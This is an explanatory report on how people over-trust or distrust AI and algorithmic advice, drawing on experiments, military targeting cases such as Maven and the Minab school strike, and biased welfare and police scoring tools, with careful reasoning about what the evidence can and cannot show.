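Participants in the aircraft test could check the AI's advice only against a glimpse of a wing or tail. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave people in the Netherlands much clearer contrary evidence. Participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed assessment, while a colleague with a higher score had a bad one.

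In the first study, of 605 citizens, 11.5 per cent dismissed the low-scoring teacher when the score came from the algorithm and 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants. In the second, of 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant. The 1,345 civil servants in the third study followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, by 4.8 to 8.6 per cent, which is a statistically significant difference.

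Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for one form of automation bias, whether participants were more willing to follow an algorithm than a human expert, and found none. But their results don't show that participants relied on the score the right amount. The instructions described the score as 95 per cent accurate at predicting performance, which gave anyone who believed it a good reason to follow the score. The large majority who overrode it may have been sensible, or may have trusted a good predictor too little.

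The second study also tested selective adherence by giving the low-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed her when her name was El Amrani and 8.6 per cent when it was Dutch. This fits selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04), which looks for an effect in the expected direction alone. The ordinary two-sided test gives *p* = 0.08.

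Most of the difference between the two teachers' dismissal rates also came from people who thought that consultants had produced the score. They dismissed El Amrani in 12.9 per cent of cases and the teacher with a Dutch name in 6.2 per cent. Among people who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The study was too small to establish that the gap depends on the source of the score, but it gives little support to the fear that algorithms give people an acceptable excuse to discriminate.

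The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing El Amrani in 5.0 per cent of cases and the teacher with a Dutch name in 8.3 per cent. The direction was the same for both kinds of advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal, which they say made officials wary of both algorithms and ethnic discrimination. Dutch tax officials using a discriminatory risk tool had wrongly accused families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the survey went out in February. A third of the participants cited the scandal when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms.

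If the scandal explains why officials were wary of algorithms, those who did not know that public bodies use them should be less wary. Among the 498 officials who did not know, 6.9 per cent of those shown an algorithm's score followed it, compared with 8.8 per cent of those shown the consultants' score, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.43). This supports the explanation only weakly, because a gap is harder to detect in a smaller group and this one was in the same direction as before.

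The check also covers only distrust of algorithms, not the treatment of El Amrani. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that civil servants may have produced that result because they were answering a panel with links to the government and wanted to appear fair. They consider a genuine change of attitude more plausible, but their data cannot rule out the other explanation because both would produce the same answers. A survey of civil servants from before the scandal, or a record of their decisions in real cases, would have helped to distinguish the two.

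### Decisions to launch or kill

A nuclear simulation produced far more over-trust. In *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao describes an experiment in which 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean attack and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but an AI system put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

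Of the participants whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those who had no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail badly once. These are about 11, 3 and 4 people, so a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, and Tao notes that participants might have followed a credible human assessment just as readily. Two-thirds of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Still, the two AI groups differed only in the adviser's record, so the contrast between them supports the idea that a run of good results discourages people from checking.

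In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. When a robot adviser disagreed with them at random, participants reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill in most cases. The random objections contained no information about the target, although participants had no way of knowing this. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and people trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike.

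*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a much larger group of military personnel, 2,015 Israelis, on a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in the Schneier on Security post *AI for Military Support* (2026), they by contrast showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Information explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion. According to a reader's comment under the post, the researchers compared the AI with human analysts, and the explanations consisted of three points of source data. Preferring an analyst is a mistake only if the AI is at least as accurate, so the experiment is stronger evidence that participants distrusted the AI than that they were wrong to do so.

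People's own accounts also suggest distrust. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military moral dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot understood right and wrong, and none of those it advised mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice or admit that advice has influenced them. Similar caution applies to surveys, such as Lushenko's (2026) study of what shapes trust in AI among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, *AI, trust, and the war room*. In the aircraft test, cadets and civilians had nearly the same average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

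### Officials with real cases

Experiments in working agencies have real stakes, but researchers seldom know which outputs were wrong. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial (*N* = 4,681) in which some American child-protection staff saw an algorithm's risk prediction while deciding which reports to investigate. Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 per cent. Staff shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the predictions mechanically, and the researchers calculate that staff and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. This is strong evidence that officials can use a score without simply deferring to it, but it does not show how often they accepted a wrong one.

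AI outputs can also influence people in ways that a count of accepted and rejected outputs would miss. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed. The aim was to direct more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers revised their beliefs and changed how they divided their effort, but not in the intended way.

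Two studies without random assignment disagree about whether child protection staff defer to algorithmic risk scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. *Routinized Deference* (2025) argues that staff under time pressure defer to the algorithm by default. In its national records from 2010 to 2023, agencies that adopted such tools did not investigate more cases but confirmed abuse or neglect in a substantially smaller share of them. Deference could explain the smaller share, but so could a tool that selects weaker cases or a change in the standard of proof. The transcripts are more direct evidence of how staff think, at least in the discussions they cover.

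### Why the results conflict

Tao compared people who had AI advice with people who had no advice, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with human consultants. If Tao's participants would have followed a general's advice as readily as the AI's, the nuclear experiment would show no automation bias by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's standard. Nobody knows, also, how many of their Dutch participants would have dismissed the low-scoring teacher without seeing a score. An agency deciding whether to buy a tool needs the comparison with no advice to learn what the tool will change, while an agency replacing its consultants with software needs the comparison with human advice.

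The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. Most people noticed when a teacher's low score contradicted a written assessment saying the teacher was good. Advice was harder to check when people saw a half-hidden aircraft for ten seconds or had under two minutes to read 25 indicators. High stakes alone don't explain the pattern. The Israeli personnel grew more sceptical when a strike endangered more people, but Tao's participants with a reliable AI launched nuclear strikes more than three times as often as those without one. Tao's participants had just seen the AI succeed four times in a row, which may have outweighed their caution.

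Imaginary stakes could distort the results in either direction. Tao points out that a real crisis might make people more vigilant, but that stress and months of good experience with a system might make them less so. A school-board member in a survey loses nothing by overriding a score, whereas a real official may have to justify the decision to a manager. The AI also errs more often in experiments than in most offices. It was wrong about half the time in the aircraft test, and an agency would quickly drop a tool with that record. Steady accuracy tends to make people less watchful, so they may miss a larger share of the errors when a tool is usually right.

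The aircraft, school-board and nuclear experiments also measured only commission errors. In the aircraft test, participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer, so the researchers could not see whether the lack of a recommendation made anyone careless.

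## What happened when military and intelligence staff relied on AI?

Researchers running an experiment know which outputs were wrong and what each participant saw, but armed forces usually keep that information secret. Accounts of real operations therefore draw on satellite images, leaks and anonymous officials. The best-documented case is an American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, and even in that case the Pentagon has published no findings.

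### What the Maven Smart System does

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes two parts of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Computer-vision models trained on drone video and other imagery detect objects such as vehicles, and the Maven Smart System brings many feeds into a single display. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its role in targeting, and Palantir took over.

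According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), staff plan strikes in the Maven Smart System by clicking and dragging, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. The system can suggest targets and help staff rank them and match them with munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. An error can therefore start in several places. A vision model may mistake a truck for a missile launcher, a summary may leave out a warning, or the display may show an old record as current.

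O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the system's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

### Minab: how a school stayed on a target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that the building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 it became separate from the base, with its own fence, three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Satellite images showed these changes, and the school had had an online presence for years.

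The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts judged that fragments were consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

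Events inside the military are less certain, because the accounts come from press reports on an unpublished inquiry. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

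Central Command officers then created the strike coordinates from the outdated entry, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* cites a March New York Times report for this.

Several checks could have caught the mistake. Under American doctrine, targeting officers are supposed to confirm what a site is now used for rather than accept an inherited label. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer working from the old label would have found nothing wrong. Target vetting, an optional step, tests the intelligence behind a target, but nobody has established whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally look over targets in the last day or two before a strike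 and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if something looks odd. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

These checks offer much less protection if they all use the same record. If four reviewers using separate evidence each caught half of all wrong entries, only one wrong entry in 16 would get past all four. But if all four looked only at the same database entry, every wrong entry would get through.

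### The differing death tolls

Early reports gave higher death tolls than most later ones. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more, as Iranian authorities had, while Just Security reported at least 165. An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Middle East Eye, said that 168 children had died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations letter in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and that a UN fact-finding mission later counted 157.

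| Count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | at least 175 | not given |
| Iranian foreign ministry | not given | 168 |
| UN letter, July | at least 168 | not given |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | 123 |
| O'Connor, November | 156 | 120 |

The Airwars (2026) count is the best-supported minimum, because its researchers spent months identifying the victims. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* says they identified 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. They may have missed some victims. Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Just Security describes three impacts, the UN mission two, and Airwars at least two.

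### Was over-trust in Maven one of the causes?

In March, the people who spoke to Albergotti blamed human analysts for missing the school or failing to record it, an error they thought AI would have been unlikely to make. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound was a fixed site that planners had probably listed long before the war. Officials also told reporters that an AI error was unlikely, although investigators were still examining the possibility.

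In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's account of the report, military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. It did not report that the software ordered the strike.

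The two accounts agree that the old record was wrong and that people were responsible for it, but disagree about whether Maven did anything important with it. Bloomberg's sources were probably better placed to know, since they had worked on the review, while Albergotti's were speaking less than three weeks after the strike. But all of the sources were anonymous, and some may have had reasons to shift blame. For example, an officer who approved the target might prefer to blame Maven, and a supporter of Maven an old database.

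Just Security suggests how both accounts could be true. If Maven took in the old label without checking it, the software passed on an existing error and gave it "a false aura of analytical confidence". A planner who reads an entry in a 1980s database may wonder how old it is, but the same entry looks like fresh analysis when it appears on a modern screen in a ranked list of recommended targets.

The military had made similar mistakes without such software. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Bad data alone can therefore cause such a strike. But this history also weakens the defence that staff had no reason to doubt Maven's list, because government auditors had criticised the underlying database in 2020.

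Haste is another possible cause. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and a former State Department official told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. But staff could have checked a fixed site on an old list before the war began. If a first look at current images took ten minutes per site, 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or roughly a week's work for four people. More thorough reviews would take longer, but at this site a reviewer only needed to notice a playground.

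The problem may have been too few skilled people rather than too little time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. That person may still have over-trusted the AI and approved the site without looking at it closely.

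### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Analysts also receive more public information about civilian activity, and staff must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

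Comparing a target list with online maps or business directories is a sensible use of software. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so even a simple automated search might have flagged it. But the check could also create a new kind of over-trust. Analysts who learn that Maven flags outdated entries may treat the lack of a flag as proof that a building is military. This omission error would be most likely for places with little public information, such as a rural clinic without a website. Maven also cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong entry can remain there for other users.

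Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials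 planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

### The Chinese ship

At Minab, Maven passed on an error that people had made years earlier, but in a near miss that spring, a chatbot apparently made the error itself. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes an intelligence report circulated in the US military which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The investigation relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode.

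*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified what was on board. The analyst had AI write up this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which went out to the military. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

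Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is the source's judgement, since nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

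If the sources are right, the analyst and the officers who received the report relied on the AI in different ways. The analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo and could have compared its answer with the manifest and the intercepts. The officers may not have known that a chatbot was involved or that its answer could be checked. Their trust would have been reasonable for an ordinary report in that format, but the second use of AI had hidden the reason to be careful. A line at the top stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with the passage it relied on, would have given them something to check.

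Somebody eventually caught the error by reading the evidence, but it is unclear whether a rule required that check or one official happened to be suspicious. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. One incident also cannot show how common such errors are. Analysts may catch many false answers before they write a report, and other false reports may never be discovered because nobody compares them with the evidence.

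### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of the AI system Lavender raises the problem of how carefully staff can check a very long list of people. *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, by Yuval Abraham (+972 Magazine and Local Call, April 2024), cites interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. By their account, the army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

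Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The true number could be higher or lower, because the sources also said the army changed the score at which the system marked someone. The check could catch very few of these mistakes; for example, a man who shared a name with a militant would pass it however careful the officer was.

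The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct without the records of those examinations.

A later New York Times investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (December 2024), put more weight on commanders' orders. It reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Abraham's sources had described similar limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant.

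These limits could matter more than the error rate. In 100 strikes on suspected junior militants, a 10 per cent error rate would mean that ten of the suspects were the wrong men. A limit of 15 civilians per strike would allow the same 100 strikes to kill up to 1,500 bystanders. Most strikes would not reach the limit, but even a perfectly accurate list would not protect those bystanders. A permissive rule also leads to more deaths when the list gives officers thousands of names to act on.

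### Did early Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

In a study for Airwars, Shabibi tried to measure the effect of AI across a whole campaign. The journalist Katrina Manson reported that American forces introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared the alleged American strikes and civilian deaths it had recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

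| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this could be chance. A difference of that size would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

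The rules of the campaign changed during the same period. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

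Checking when civilian harm rose is a better test than the simple before-and-after comparison, because the "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules. If harm had already risen by the autumn of 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause. If it rose only after Maven arrived, the evidence against Maven would be stronger, though still not conclusive. Comparing the campaign with a similar one that had the new rules but no Maven would help more.

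Counting deaths is difficult. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, using incidents with fair or confirmed evidence, whereas American forces acknowledge five. The new study's minimum of 104 deaths over four years is higher than the older minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the new count probably includes weaker reports or later revisions. This need not distort the trend if Airwars treated both periods alike, but local media may have reported more deaths as the campaign attracted attention.

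The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused more deaths. Its narrower finding is better supported. Shabibi found no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures. Users had reason to be cautious about the early models, which Manson writes correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models were first trained on drone footage that the military had filmed there.

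During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, the commander was wrong to infer that its passengers were enemies. The published evidence does not show whether he based that inference on the software, the vehicle's position or the danger of the raid.

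### Separating over-trust from other causes

To identify over-trust, investigators need to know what a person could have seen and whether they would have checked the same claim more carefully if it had come from another source. No published account includes both, but most of the records needed to fill the gaps probably exist.

| Case | Records needed | What would point to over-trust |
|---|---|---|
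| Minab | Maven's logs and reviewers' notes for the first day's targets | Staff checked current images less often for sites Maven recommended than for sites people nominated |
| Chinese ship | The analyst's chatbot session, the manifest and the intercepts | The documents contradicted the chatbot, or did not support it, and the analyst could have seen this |
| Gaza | Case files and review times for a sample of wrongly marked men | Officers approved names despite contrary evidence in the file and enough time to read it |
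| Somalia and Barisha | A list of strikes that used Maven, with its detections and the video | Crews acted on detections that the video plainly contradicted |

Bad data is the better explanation for a case if a careful reviewer with all the information available at the time would have made the same decision. That seems unlikely at Minab, where public images showed the school. It remains possible for the ship, because nobody has published the intelligence the chatbot used.

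Investigators could test whether haste caused mistakes by comparing decisions on similar cases with different review times. If officers with 10 minutes caught mistakes that officers with 20 seconds missed, slowing down would help. If both groups approved the same wrong names, the file lacked the necessary evidence or the officers were not looking for it.

Permissive rules are the more likely cause when commanders would have approved the same strike with accurate information. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the Minab site from the target list if they had known it was a school, so permissive rules do not explain that strike. In Gaza, according to both Abraham and the New York Times, officers could approve a strike knowing that it might kill 15 or 20 civilians, so those deaths could occur without any error by Lavender.

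## How does bias get into the tools governments use?

The outdated label at Minab concerned one building. When records are wrong in the same direction about a whole group of people, a tool built on them is biased because it repeats the error for members of that group. A tool can also be biased because officials checked some people more than others, because it uses an input, such as language, that can indicate where someone's family came from, or because it is less accurate on some faces.

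### Labels that record suspicion

Developers train a machine-learning model on past cases, each marked with an answer called a label. A welfare office rarely knows who cheated, so the labels often record what its caseworkers concluded about the people they investigated.

Rotterdam used a predictive model until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, says developers trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, with 315 inputs for each person. Some inputs were opinions, such as a caseworker's view of someone's ability to convince others. Being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch raised a person's risk score. If earlier investigators had been quicker to find fault with people who spoke little Dutch, the model would have learned to give such people higher scores. The city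 could not have known, because it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In 2018 Austria's public employment service piloted AMAS, a system that scored job seekers' chances of finding work. People given more than a 66 per cent chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months received less support, on the assumption that they would manage alone. By that measure a waitress with a three-month summer contract is a success, even if she is unemployed again in October. The records used to calculate the scores also describe people whom caseworkers had already helped, so a high score does not show that someone would find work without help.

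In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2025), Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues rebuilt the version for young adults from published coefficients. They used data on 678 job seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014, and tested the model on 30 per cent of them. Its predictions were right about 67 per cent of the time. A rule predicting that nobody would find work would have done about as well, because roughly two-thirds did not meet the 90-day test. People predicted to find work would have lost support, but half of them did not find work.

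Nearly all of those wrong denials fell on women. Among job seekers who did not find work, the model wrongly predicted success for 7 per cent. The rate was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, so the rate for men must have been close to zero. But the test group had about 200 people, which means roughly ten wrong denials, and a larger test might find a different gap. When Achterhold and colleagues adjusted the model's outputs separately for each sex, the gap shrank to 4 points, but only 38 per cent of the predictions of success were then correct.

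Critics objected that the main AMAS model lowered women's scores. In the version for young adults, being female raised the score, but having a child lowered it for women and not for men. A higher score meant less help, so an auditor has to know what a score leads to before she can say whom it disadvantages.

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in 2020 for lack of a legal basis. The employment service won its appeal, and the authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court. In December 2023 that court sent the case back for the lower court to examine how far caseworkers' decisions depended on the score. Two weeks earlier, in the German credit-scoring case SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Under that test, a tool's legal status can change if staff rely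 too heavily on its scores.

### Who gets checked, and what the model learns

Uneven checking can make one group look more dishonest than another, even if every investigator is fair and competent. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants and a true error rate of 5 per cent. Officials pick people at random within each group and find every error in the files they open, but they investigate twice as many people in the first group. They will therefore find about twice as many errors in that group.

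| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with errors | 500 | 500 |
| Claimants investigated | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors recorded | 100 | 50 |
| Rate learned if everyone uninvestigated counts as clean | 1% | 0.5% |
| Rate learned from investigated cases only | 5% | 5% |

A model that treats everyone who wasn't investigated as error-free learns that the first group is twice as risky. In general, if a group's true error rate is *e* and officials investigate a share *s* of the group, this model learns the rate *e* × *s*, so it cannot distinguish a group that makes more errors from one that officials investigate more. A model trained only on investigated cases divides the errors found by the number of people investigated, so it learns the true rate for both groups.

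That remedy depends on choosing cases at random within each group. Suppose officials had opened files in the second group only after a strong tip, and found errors in 100 of the 1,000. The model trained on investigated cases would then learn an error rate of 10 per cent for the second group and 5 per cent for the first, so the second group would look twice as risky. A random sample from each group avoids both mistakes, although it means investigating some people who are not under suspicion.

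The tool's results then feed back into its data. If the office has 3,000 investigations to assign next year and divides them in proportion to the learned risk, it again assigns 2,000 to the first group and 1,000 to the second, and again records 100 errors in the first and 50 in the second. The false difference persists but doesn't grow. If the office instead assigns all 3,000 investigations to the group with the higher score, it records 150 errors there and none in the other group. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) showed mathematically that software trained on the crimes police discover can keep sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. The paper's correction gives less weight to crimes found where police were already likely to be.

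Bias can enter when officers choose whom to scan. In 2025, police in South Wales used a smartphone app to compare the faces of 271 people with custody photographs and other databases. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of the people scanned, but 11 per cent of those arrested in the area and about 7 per cent of its population. Even if the app's error rates were the same for everyone, a group that officers scan at a higher rate would get more false matches per head. Arrests are a fairer comparison than population because police meant most scans for suspects, though arrests also reflect where officers look. The force said that the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach.

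The Dutch government's SyRI system linked tax, benefit and other records to find likely fraud, and officials used it only in what they called problem districts. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The court also noted the risk that SyRI would make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background.

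### Nationality, poverty and other proxies

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used nationality as a direct input to its model. From 2013 a self-learning program scored applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores, and that the officials had no information about why an application had scored high. Citizenship and ethnicity overlap so much that the model could sort people by origin without any record of their ethnicity.

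The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros in December 2021. The authority found that the use of nationality in the risk system was unlawful and discriminatory, and that in 2018 the administration still held data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier.

The model selected people for scrutiny, but other decisions caused most of the harm. Officials treated a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution as grounds to reclaim a whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The parliamentary inquiry's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) held parliament and the courts responsible along with ministers and the tax administration. Removing nationality from the model's inputs might have made the selection more even, but the selected families would still have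 faced ruin.

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, built its model from files that inspectors had audited after a random draw, so the model did not simply learn where inspectors had looked before. But the model still used proxies. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, obtained the code of older versions and found, in an analysis published in November 2023, that a low income, unemployment, a home in a poor district or a disability allowance combined with work all raised a person's score.

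CNAF can reply that people whose income changes every month do receive more wrong payments, because the rules are complicated and they must report each change. If so, the score is accurate, and the objection is that it places the burden of inspections on people who are already poor or disabled. CNAF could have measured the burden on each group, but it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring.

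Deleting a sensitive input seldom removes the bias, because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. Amsterdam left nationality and ethnicity out of its welfare model, and the first version still wrongly selected non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

### Police face search: the same program, different error rates

British police make around 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera. The program gives each custody photograph a similarity score and returns those that score above a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigator are supposed to check these results.

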